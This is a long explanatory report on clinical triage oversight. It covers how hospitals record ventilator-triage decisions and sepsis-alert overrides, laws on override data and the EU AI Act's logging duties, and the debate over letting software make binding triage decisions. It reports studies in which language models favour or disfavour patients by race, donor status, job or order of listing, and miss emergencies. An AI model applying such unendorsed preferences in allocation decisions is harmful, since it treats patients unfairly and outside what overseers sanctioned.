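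The court published its ruling eight weeks before the 2025 deadline. According to the federal law gazette notice, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), all of section 5c is void, so the documentation and notification duties ended along with the voting rule. German doctors must still keep ordinary treatment records, but section 5c no longer requires them to record triage votes.

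### A record of a disputed ventilator decision

The hypothetical pneumonia patient with a SOFA score of 12 can illustrate a fuller record. Her hospital follows New York's guidelines, and her attending physician believes the score overstates her acute illness because her creatinine has been high for years.

| Field | Example entry | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Time and rules | April 9, 2:10 p.m.; 2015 guidelines | Which rules applied? |
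| Supply | One ventilator free, two patients waiting | Was there a shortage? |
| Score by organ | Lungs 4, clotting 2, liver 1, circulation 3, brain 0, kidneys 2; total 12 | Did staff calculate the score correctly? |
| Measurements | Creatinine 2.0 at 11:40 a.m.; no missing or estimated values | Were the data complete and recent? |
| Protocol's result | Blue, the lowest category | What did the rule prescribe? |
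| Decision | Triage officer refused the ventilator | Who decided, and did the officer follow the rule? |
| Dissent | Attending physician: creatinine was 1.9 for ten years | Did the treating doctor object, and why? |
| Officer's reply | Applied the cut-off as written | Did the officer consider the objection? |
| Appeal | Filed at 2:25 p.m. for failure to consider kidney history; committee upheld the refusal at 2:50 p.m. | Was the appeal prompt, and on what ground? |
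| Other patient | Ventilator went to a patient in the red category | Who received the resource? |
| Care and outcome | Oxygen by mask; died April 11 | What happened next? |

Without the dissent, a later reviewer would see a routine refusal. If the same objection appears in 30 records, the committee has a reason to re-examine how the protocol scores kidney disease. The organ scores would also help it evaluate possible fixes. Massachusetts's limit on kidney points, for example, would not have changed this patient's total, because she had only 2.

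### What the software stores when an alert fires

A hospital's record system typically stores the patient, the time, the type of alert, the score that triggered it, the recipient and the response. It may also store a reason code (a short explanation the clinician chooses from a list) and sometimes a written comment. Any later orders for tests or drugs have their own time stamps.

The data may have no entry for an override. In the Seoul study of medication alerts, Yoo and colleagues had to infer overrides from doctors' orders. Their data included the time of each alert and order, drug codes, the doctor's department and career stage, and the patient's urgency level and main complaint.

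The two clinicians who checked these inferences agreed well (kappa = 0.82), but they had to discuss some cases to decide whether the doctor had overridden the alert.

### What alert logs miss

A log may show that the software sent an alert but not whether anyone read it. Recording when someone opened the alert helps, although the person may have opened it only to reach the chart underneath.

Reason codes can be misleading because clinicians sometimes choose whichever one closes the window fastest. The list may also lack the true reason. Penn State's list, for example, had no code for patients already under treatment. If doctors there chose "recent surgery" instead, the hospital might adjust the alert for surgical patients when the problem was that it kept firing after treatment had begun.

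Logs often omit conversations about an alert. If a nurse phones a doctor and they agree to wait, the log may show only that the nurse dismissed the alert. Disagreement can also be recorded as acceptance. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis, drew blood after a sepsis alert that she believed was wrong. Software that inferred her response from the test would have recorded that she followed the recommendation.

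An alert log contains nothing about patients who never triggered an alert. A hospital has to search other records to find cases of sepsis that the software missed or that occurred while its alerts were silenced.

### A record of a dismissed sepsis alert

In this version of the bowel-surgery example, the nurse dismisses the 3:00 alert but arranges to check the patient again.

| Field | Example entry | Later question |
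|---|---|---|
| Software | Version 2, threshold 25 | Has the tool or its setting changed since? |
| Score and main inputs | 31; faster pulse, creatinine doubled | What triggered the alert? |
| Delivery | Sent at 3:00, opened at 3:06 | Did someone open it, and how soon? |
| Recipient | Bedside nurse | Did it reach someone caring for the patient? |
| Response | Dismissed at 3:14; reason code "other cause" | Was this an override? |
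| Comment | In pain and drinking little; no fever | What did the nurse observe? |
| Conversation | Surgical resident agreed by phone at 3:10 | Who shared in the decision? |
| Plan | Repeat pulse and blood pressure, test lactate at 4:00 | How long might a mistake go unnoticed? |
| Later care | Lactate normal; received fluids but no antibiotics | Did staff carry out the plan? |
| Case review | Two reviewers considered the dismissal reasonable | Was it justified by the evidence at the time? |

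Software could fill in the first five fields, but the nurse would have to choose the reason code. Recording the comment, conversation and plan might take her another minute. One entry for each of the 187 flagged patients in the earlier Michigan calculation would take about three hours in total, compared with 31 hours for checking the patients. Writing an entry for every repeated alert would take far longer, so a hospital could ask for comments only when a clinician dismisses a patient's first alert or when the score rises sharply.

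### Why a log can't show who was right

Suppose the nurse had instead called a doctor, who gave the man antibiotics at 3:20, and he stayed well. The antibiotics might have stopped an infection early, or he might never have had one. The log would be the same in both cases, because treatment can prevent the outcome that would have proved the alert correct.

If a patient dies after being refused a ventilator, nobody can tell from her record whether she would have lived with one. Suppose a hospital refuses ventilators to 100 patients and 95 die. The log would look the same whether ventilators would have saved 10 of those 95 patients or 60.

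An override can be wrong even when the patient it favors survives. Suppose a triage officer gives the last ventilator to the lower-ranked of two patients. That patient lives, and the other dies. If the survivor would have recovered without the ventilator and the other patient would have lived with it, following the ranking would have saved both.

Clinicians are also less likely to test patients whose sepsis alerts they dismissed, so the records can miss wrong dismissals. Suppose they dismiss one alert for each of 700 patients, 70 of whom have sepsis. If later tests identify only 35 of these cases, the clinicians will seem to have been right 95 percent of the time, when the true figure is 90 percent.

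This difference could reverse the hospital's conclusion. If a wrong dismissal does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, dismissals must be right about 91 percent of the time to do more good than harm. The clinicians would appear to meet that standard when they did not.

### Blinded review and other partial remedies

In a blinded case review, clinicians judge a past decision after the hospital removes the decision-maker's name and everything staff learned later, including how the patient fared. Two reviewers independently say what they would have done, and a third can settle disagreements. For a sepsis case, the hospital can also hide the alert at first, then show it and ask whether it changes the reviewers' opinions.

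Hiding the outcome from reviewers matters because a dismissal looks much worse to someone who knows the patient died. But the method tests whether a decision was reasonable, not whether it led to the best result. Reviewers also depend on notes that the decision-maker may have written, and they can share the decision-maker's mistaken beliefs. They may often disagree with each other, as the triage officers did in the Canadian pilot of an influenza protocol.

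A hospital can reduce the problem of unchecked dismissals by examining a random sample of the patients involved. If it checks 100 and finds sepsis in 10, it can estimate that about 10 percent of all dismissals were wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 18 percent. Checking 400 and finding 40 would narrow the range to about 7 to 13 percent. The checks must happen soon after the dismissal, because later reviewers can't get results from blood tests that nobody ordered at the time.

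Researchers can test a ventilator protocol by applying it to the records of treated patients, whose outcomes are known, as in the simulation of New York's rules described earlier. *How Common SOFA and Ventilator Time Trial Criteria Would Have Performed* did the same with 884 critically ill COVID-19 patients at one center, of whom 742 (84 percent) would have had their ventilators reallocated. Fewer of these patients might have survived with the poorer care available in a severe shortage, so this approach may overestimate how many deaths a protocol would cause.

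A protocol that uses lotteries could provide better evidence during the crisis. Suppose 40 patients in the same category enter a lottery for 20 ventilators. If 12 of the 20 winners survive and 2 of the 20 losers do, ventilators raised survival in that group by about 50 percentage points. The lottery makes the two groups similar on average, but an estimate from so few patients would be imprecise. The hospital can make this comparison only if it records every entrant, including the losers. Even then, it would learn the average benefit for the group, not whether a particular patient would have lived.

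### Using logs to improve a tool

A hospital can use a log to improve its software without deciding who was right in each case. *Improving Provider Adoption With Adaptive Clinical Decision Support Surveillance* (Khan, Richardson and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that calculated the risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The tool appeared when doctors in two New York emergency departments ordered certain tests. A dashboard tracked how often the tool appeared and how often doctors completed it and used it to place orders.

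Doctors rarely used the tool, but the dashboard did not show why. In focus groups, they said that it appeared when they were looking for other conditions and did not let them order a CT scan for patients at intermediate risk. So the designers removed one of the triggers, allowed those scans and added a question about whether the doctor was considering an embolism.

| | Completion rate before | Completion rate after |
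|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 6.5% | 29.3% |
| Second hospital | 14.7% | 42.6% |

Removing the tool's unnecessary appearances would raise the rate even if doctors used it no more than before. But the number of completed uses also rose, from about 23 to 82 a month at the first hospital and from 47 to 111 at the second. The changes probably made the tool more useful to doctors, though the study had no comparison group and did not report whether patients received better diagnoses.

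The designers learned more by asking doctors what was wrong with the tool than they would have by ranking the doctors by completion rate. The doctors might have been less candid if they had expected their answers to count against them.

### Whether override data can be used against clinicians

The Right to Override Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would limit the sharing of data about individual clinicians. Its definition of override data covers any data on whether someone followed or departed from a system's output, including metadata and audit records, so even a log of alerts that a nurse accepted would count.

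Employers would have to prohibit sharing override data about a specific professional, or about a group whose members others could reasonably identify. A hospital could probably circulate the override rate for a ward with 40 nurses, but not for a night shift with two. Staff could still report outputs that often needed overriding. The Office for Civil Rights, the federal agency that reviewed states' triage plans, would handle complaints about violations.

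The protection has two exceptions. A hospital could share the data to inform a patient or her representative about a decision in her care, or in a civil, criminal or administrative case involving malpractice, negligence or any violation of law. If the man with the bowel surgery had died of sepsis, his family's lawyers might obtain the entry showing that the nurse dismissed the alert at 3:14.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 might protect part of a hospital's later review of an override, because it covers certain analyses that hospitals prepare for patient-safety organizations. It does not cover the original medical record, so it would not protect an override entry there.

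Override data could also be used in a disciplinary hearing. The bill does not define "sharing", so it is unclear whether a manager could check the hospital's own system to see which of the algorithm's outputs a nurse had dismissed. The bill bans punishment only for overrides that meet its conditions. An employer could therefore cite the log to argue that an override did not meet them, perhaps because the decision was outside the nurse's scope of practice.

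A nurse who expects this may choose a vague reason code and leave the comment blank. The hospital then learns less, and she loses a record she could have used to defend herself. A detailed entry might show that she examined the patient, consulted a doctor and planned another check. Good records can also help a triage officer. Anantham and colleagues note that following nationally agreed guidelines can be strong evidence that a doctor met the standard of care.

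Removing names from the data used for learning would ease some of these fears, but it can hide a problem with one person's decisions. In the Canadian pilot, for example, a combined total would have hidden the fact that two officers were behind most of the disputes. A hospital could replace names with permanent codes and let only a small review group match a code to a name when patients may be at risk. Courts might still be able to order the hospital to disclose the names.

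### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, including AI for emergency triage, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 12, the logs must help identify when a system may create a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the developer monitor the system after release and help the hospital monitor its operation.

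Developers and hospitals must each keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. A hospital may need to keep them longer, because a family might sue two years later or a committee might compare several winters. The Act's retention duties start on the same postponed dates as its rules on human oversight.

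The EU AI Act requires the logs of some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, to include at least certain details, among them the identity of the people who verified the results. The Act has no similar list for triage or sepsis software. A developer might therefore argue that a log of scores, times and technical faults is enough, even if it doesn't include who rejected a recommendation or why. A hospital that wants those details should ask for fields to record them when it buys the system, since adding fields later may require the developer's help.

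## Whether software should hold the final triage decision

The tools described so far leave the last step to a person, even when that person has little freedom. A triage officer in New York must apply a fixed cut-off but still reads the result and gives the order. The US military has funded research on software that would take over that step.

### Four degrees of authority

Suppose one ventilator is free in a hospital that follows New York's guidelines. A woman with pneumonia has a SOFA score of 12, which puts her in the blue category. A man who also needs the ventilator is in the yellow category, so the software ranks him first. The woman's attending physician knows that her creatinine has been high for ten years. If her kidney score were one point lower, she would be yellow too, and the hospital would choose between them at random.

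If the software only advises, it recommends giving the ventilator to the man, but neither patient gets it until the triage officer decides. If the officer is busy, both patients wait while the ventilator sits unused.

If the software's decision stands unless a person objects, it might assign the ventilator to the man if no one objects within ten minutes. To prevent that, the attending physician would have to reach the officer within that time.

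If the software decides and its decision can be appealed later, staff connect the man to the ventilator at once. If the woman's appeal succeeds, the hospital must either take the ventilator from him or promise her the next one, and she may die before it is free.

If the software decides finally, her physician can't change the result. A committee might still correct the rule for future patients.

| Software's authority | Who must act | Who bears the delay | Who answers for an error |
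|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | The triage officer, every time | Both patients | The officer |
| Decides unless a person objects | Anyone who wants a different result, before the deadline | Both patients, for a fixed time | The officer who could have objected, and the hospital that set the deadline |
| Decides subject to appeal | The losing patient's family or physician | The losing patient | The hospital, and the committee if it upholds the error |
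| Decides finally | Nobody | Nobody waits for a review | The hospital that adopted the software, and perhaps its developer |

The last column shows who could reasonably be expected to answer, though a court might assign liability differently.

Waiting for a triage officer's decision leaves ventilators idle. If 24 ventilators come free each day across a hospital system and each sits unused for an hour until the officer decides, an average of one is idle at any time.

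New York's guidelines already make a simple score nearly binding, so replacing the triage officer with software would probably change few results, but it would remove the person with authority to stop a result that makes no sense.

### The case for binding decisions

The clearest call for software that decides alone comes from a request for proposals by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA sought algorithms that could take on "human-off-the-loop" responsibilities in difficult domains such as combat medical triage. It defined difficult domains as those where trusted decision-makers disagree and no right answer exists. If experts disagree, keeping one of them in charge doesn't guarantee a better decision.

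Giving triage officers the final decision doesn't guarantee consistency. One pair of officers in the Canadian pilot disagreed in 80 percent of their cases. A program that adds up SOFA points produces the same result for the same record at any hour and in any hospital.

Speed is a second advantage, especially when casualties arrive together. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which has worked with DARPA, argues in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026) that more confidence in delegating could allow larger groups to be triaged and treated sooner, with an experienced medic's principles as the guide.

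Software may also be harder to influence. A hospital's chief executive can phone a triage officer about a wealthy donor, but can't easily sway a program that never receives the donor's name.

A human decision-maker is most valuable if she knows something the software doesn't. In a study at seven Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, nurses apparently added little such knowledge. More than 500 nurses predicted which emergency patients would be admitted, across nearly 50,000 visits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. The medical reference service Epocrates reports that the nurses' predictions were 81.6 percent accurate and the machine-learning model's were 85.4 percent accurate. Combining the two did no better than the model alone. But it is much easier to check a prediction about admission than a decision about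 who should get the last ventilator.

Finally, binding software would spare clinicians from choosing who dies. The Idaho clinician who helped write the state's guidelines had hoped to spare them that choice. But the AODA Alliance's warning about Ontario's calculator also applies here, because this relief could lead doctors to stop questioning the software's result.

### The case against binding decisions

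Gandhi and Balas (2026) argue in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* that identifiable people should remain responsible for allocation, with language models only supporting them. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, a review for intensive-care doctors, puts triage in its highest-risk tier and would restrict uses in that tier to supervised research or pilots in which everyone knows who is accountable.

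One reason to let doctors override the software is that the record may lack the decisive fact, such as the pneumonia patient's kidney history. The hospital could add facts that the designers anticipated to the data, but a doctor can also raise one that nobody anticipated, such as a mislabeled blood sample.

Software can also repeat the same error at every hospital. Suppose 100 hospitals make 50 triage decisions each. If their officers are wrong 10 percent of the time, they make 500 errors, spread across all kinds of patients. A program that is wrong 8 percent of the time makes 400. But if all 400 involve the 1,000 patients with chronic kidney disease, 40 percent of those patients are triaged wrongly.

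Defenders can fairly reply that a developer can fix a repeated error with one update, while retraining 100 officers takes much longer. But someone has to find the error first, and as with SOFA, the deaths of refused patients would help to hide it.

Triage software's accountability should be compared with that of the informal rationing during COVID-19, which often left no record. Software would at least store its inputs and result. But Gandhi and Balas warn that a stable numerical score can look objective even when irrelevant facts about the patient have influenced it. A family can ask a triage officer for her reasons, but a language model's explanation may not reveal what changed its answer.

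Public consent is the hardest of these objections to answer with better engineering. *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2026) reports that accuracy was what mattered most to people about medical AI, but that a clinician's presence raised the likelihood of choosing an AI-assisted visit by 18.4 percent. Agreeing to such a visit is very different from agreeing that software may withhold life support. A state could hold public forums on the question, as Maryland's planners did for their ventilator rules.

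*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that delegation should depend on how far the software's values differ from those of the people delegating, how accurate its beliefs are, and which actions it can take. Trusting software with every kind of problem would require nearly perfect agreement on values. A ventilator program has a much narrower task, so greater accuracy might make up for some disagreement. But a mistake can be irreversible, and the hospital would need to know what the software's values are.

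### How language models rate urgency

Most recent research on AI triage tests large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The usual task is judging how urgently a patient needs care, which is easier than choosing between two critically ill people.

The largest of these studies, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), used real records. It gave seven models short descriptions of 39,375 patients whom doctors in Thessaloniki, Greece, had already triaged on a five-level scale. Two smaller studies, *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (about 1,500 children) and *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, also used physicians' ratings as the standard.

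| Study | Rater | Kappa against physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki | DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.47 |
| Thessaloniki | Gemini 2.5 | 0.47 |
| Thessaloniki | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.40 |
| Thessaloniki | GPT-5 Thinking | 0.26 |
| Thessaloniki | GPT-5 Instant | 0.18 |
| Children | ChatGPT 4o | 0.69 |
| Children | Nurses | 0.42 |
| Children | Grok 3 | 0.31 |
| *Safety and accuracy* | ChatGPT | 0.78 |

(The Thessaloniki figures use a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. The abstract gives Claude Sonnet 4 a score of 0.47, but the detailed results give 0.40.)

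The results vary too much to support a general verdict on language models. ChatGPT 4o agreed with physicians more often than nurses did, while GPT-5 Instant hardly agreed with them. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Kappa can't show who was right when a model and a physician disagreed.

In the Thessaloniki study, the models also had to choose a destination for each patient. Claude Sonnet 4 did this best overall but was poor at identifying the sickest patients, who belonged in the shock room. It scored 0.185 for that group, on a scale where 1 means no missed patients and no mistaken assignments, compared with 0.872 for eye patients. This is the study's most worrying result for ventilator triage. Nedos and colleagues conclude that the models are suitable for supervised support but not for autonomous use.

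### The value judgment inside a recommendation

A model can rank patients well and still make bad recommendations. Ramaswamy and colleagues found in 2026 that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, did not recommend going to an emergency department in more than half of clear emergencies. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues re-examined that study's written cases, 64 emergencies and 512 others, in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026). The service had caught 48 percent of the emergencies and needlessly referred about 10 percent of the other cases. Other models caught 94 to 100 percent of the emergencies but needlessly referred 12 to 28 percent of the other cases.

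Yamin and colleagues asked each model for the probability of an emergency and, separately, for a recommendation. The probabilities ranked the cases very well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. That range includes GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health. The researchers attribute much of the difference in behavior to how each model weighs a missed emergency against a needless referral.

The break-even rule for dismissing alerts applies here too. If missing an emergency is *r* times as bad as a needless referral, a model should refer a patient when the probability of an emergency is above 1 ÷ (1 + *r*). This threshold is about 17 percent at *r* = 5 and 67 percent at *r* = 0.5. A patient with a 40 percent chance of an emergency would go to the hospital at *r* = 5 and stay home at *r* = 0.5, although the prediction is the same.

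Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50 percent, without increasing needless referrals. Some models followed such instructions closely, while Claude Fable 5 adjusted in the right direction but by less than instructed. Yamin and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because the version used in the original study is no longer available.

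Whoever sets *r* therefore holds part of the authority over triage, even if software makes every decision. If nobody sets it, the hospital adopts whatever trade-off the model has. In a ventilator shortage, nobody can set *r* by looking at one patient alone, because accepting her may mean refusing someone else.

### Choices between two patients

In October 2025, Gandhi and Balas tested that kind of choice by having a GPT-5 model choose 30,618 times between invented patients competing for a scarce service, such as a specialist appointment or a place in a home-monitoring program. None of the seven scenarios involved a ventilator. The researchers told the model that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit, so only social details differed.

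The table shows the estimated chance of selection for a patient who differs from the competitor in one detail. If the two did not differ, the chance would be 50 percent.

| Difference from the competing patient | Chance of selection |
|---|---|
| Indigenous instead of white | 81% |
| Black instead of white | 66% |
| Aged 90 instead of 60 | 41% |
| Major donor instead of non-donor | 32% |
| Friend of a hospital leader instead of no connection | 31% |
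| High-status job instead of hourly service work | 31% |

Although the model did not favor donors, it applied other preferences that no hospital had adopted. Pittsburgh's triage policy also favored some disadvantaged patients, but through a published one-point adjustment that anyone could dispute.

The order of the descriptions also mattered. The model chose the patient described first 76.6 percent of the time, so in practice a patient might gain an advantage from being entered first. When Gandhi and Balas repeated identical questions, the model gave its usual answer only 92.9 percent of the time, which weakens the argument from consistency.

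The model could not choose at random or leave the decision to a person, which probably exaggerated these effects. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) gave 12 models the option of choosing at random when asked who should receive a kidney if one patient's drinking, smoking, drug use or diet might have contributed to the illness. The models held patients about as responsible for their behavior as human participants in an earlier study did (4.43 against 4.42 on a five-point scale). But most of those participants gave the kidney to the patient less to blame, while the models usually chose at random.

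This disagreement doesn't show that the models were wrong, since New York also uses lotteries and doesn't score patients on blame. But it is a problem for anyone who wants triage software to reflect public opinion, because the public may prefer a rule that official protocols leave out.

Recommendations can also depend on how a hospital connects the model to its other systems. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of two patients with slightly different chances of successful treatment, then added one sentence of social information, such as that one was a caregiver. The model could see its earlier answer in some runs but not in others. In 16 of 32 comparisons across four models, the effect of the added sentence differed significantly between the two setups. The result of an appeal to the same model might therefore depend on whether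 the model can see its first decision.

The models' advice may even depend on who has the final say. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that they emphasized autonomy when the patient was the decision-maker, the patient's welfare when clinicians were, and collective justice when a committee was. A hospital that moved authority from doctors to a committee could get different advice about the same patient.

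### Triage software on real patients

Hospitals already use triage software in live care, but staff make the decision in the systems with published accounts. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, studied one such system at three US emergency departments, covering 170,723 visits before and after its introduction. The system, a machine-learning tool rather than a language model, predicts critical illness, emergency surgery and admission, then recommends an urgency level with a short explanation. Nurses may choose a different level.

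After nurses began using the tool, the share of patients they rated low in urgency rose from 23.9 to 35.4 percent, which sent more people to fast-track areas. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, of which Levin and colleagues, some of whom work for the vendor, attribute about 16 to the tool. The study measured patient flow and money, and it doesn't show whether triage decisions would have been better or worse if the recommendations had been binding.

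Nine emergency departments in Shanghai were piloting a similar system in 2025, according to *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*. It uses the patient's vital signs and main complaint to recommend one of four categories to the nurse. Neither the American nor the Chinese system decides who gets a ventilator.

### DARPA's In the Moment program

DARPA's In the Moment program is the most direct research on handing triage to software. *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) states the program's hypothesis that a person will be more willing to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm that can be aligned with that person.

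Researchers first measure how a medic makes hard choices, using attributes such as merit focus (the weight the medic gives to patients' moral responsibility for the situation) and affiliation focus (the preference for patients from the medic's own unit). Kitware, one of the contractors, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that a language model then rates how strongly each option reflects an attribute, and a simple calculation picks the option closest to the medic's own level.

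Suppose a medic must treat either an injured attacker or his victim first. The language model rates treating the victim at 0.9 for merit focus and treating the attacker at 0.2. The software chooses the option whose rating is closer to the medic's own level, so it chooses the victim for a medic at 0.8 and the attacker for a medic at 0.3.

If triage software is designed to decide as its user would, two medics with the same casualties could receive opposite decisions. That removes consistency, one of the main arguments for making the software's decisions binding. In a civilian hospital, an algorithm that copied a doctor's tendency to favor members of their own group would automate the favoritism that triage officers are supposed to prevent.

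In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report that 64 military medical staff preferred software aligned with their own attributes to an unaligned version 85 percent of the time. Both options were software, so the figure doesn't measure how often medics would prefer aligned software to a human colleague. Alignment was also only weakly correlated with trust (about 0.22), accounting for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust ratings.

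Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) gives the program's target as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60 to 85 percent. In its other account, Kitware defines the same figures as a preference for aligned over baseline systems, which is a much smaller claim.

In October 2025, Dstl and DARPA ran a related trial with medics at two British military sites, using desktop exercises and virtual reality. Participants reviewed the decisions of a supposed lead medic and said whether they would delegate to that person, learning only afterwards that the decisions came from an AI. Concealing the AI helps separate agreement with the decisions from feelings about machines, but a medic who trusts an unnamed colleague might refuse the same decisions from a computer. Dstl's March 2026 announcement included no results.

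These tests used simulated casualties. The second phase, which began in April 2025, extended the work to cybersecurity. *ATRACT* (2026), a separate project that would assess wounded soldiers with drones and wearable sensors, leaves the final decision to a person.

### What human approval would require

A common compromise is to let software propose each decision and require a person to approve it. This is the first of the four arrangements, in which software only advises. But if the approver has no real chance to refuse, the software in effect makes the decision.

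Time may be less of an obstacle for ventilators than for alerts. The New York City hospital system described earlier would have begun triage with about 250 ventilators in use. Reassessing every patient every 48 hours would mean 125 decisions a day. At ten minutes each, these would take about 21 hours, or three people working eight-hour shifts. Requests for new patients would add to the work, and requiring two physicians for each decision would double it. A large hospital system could probably manage this if it arranged the shifts beforehand, though Ontario's planners found that difficult.

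*Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* notes that triage nurses in emergency departments must assess each patient in three to five minutes. If reading the software's explanation takes two of those minutes, the nurse has only one to three left to examine the patient and form her own opinion.

The approver also needs information that doesn't come from the software. To review the pneumonia patient's case, the approver would need the separate organ scores, the dates of the tests, the number of free ventilators, and a way to hear from the attending physician. An approver who sees only a summary and a recommendation is likely to repeat any mistake in them. Gandhi and Balas suggest requiring clinicians to check the clinical reasons before they see a score, which could also reduce automation bias.

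Approvers must be able to reject the software's recommendation without risk to themselves. Brown and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians are often reluctant to dismiss software warnings for legal reasons. A triage officer would face similar pressure, because she can point to the protocol if a patient dies after she follows the software, but the log contains her name if a patient dies after she overrides it. The formal authority to override that the EU's oversight rules require doesn't remove this pressure.

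Even an approver with all of this can make results worse. Suppose the software is wrong in 10 of 100 decisions. An approver who corrects 6 of these but wrongly reverses 5 of the 90 correct ones reduces the number of errors to 9. If she is rushed during a surge and corrects only 3 while still reversing 5, the number rises to 12. As with the ventilator overrides discussed earlier, more than half of her overrides must be right to reduce errors. As the software improves, she has fewer errors to catch and must be more selective about overriding it.

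Before a crisis, a hospital could test whether the person who approves the software's triage recommendations catches its errors. In a rehearsal, it could plant 10 wrong recommendations among 100 practice cases, run the cases once at a normal pace and once at the pace of a surge, and count how many errors the approver stops each time. If she misses nearly all of them at the faster pace, the software is in effect deciding, and the hospital should offer patients the appeal that a decision by software calls for.
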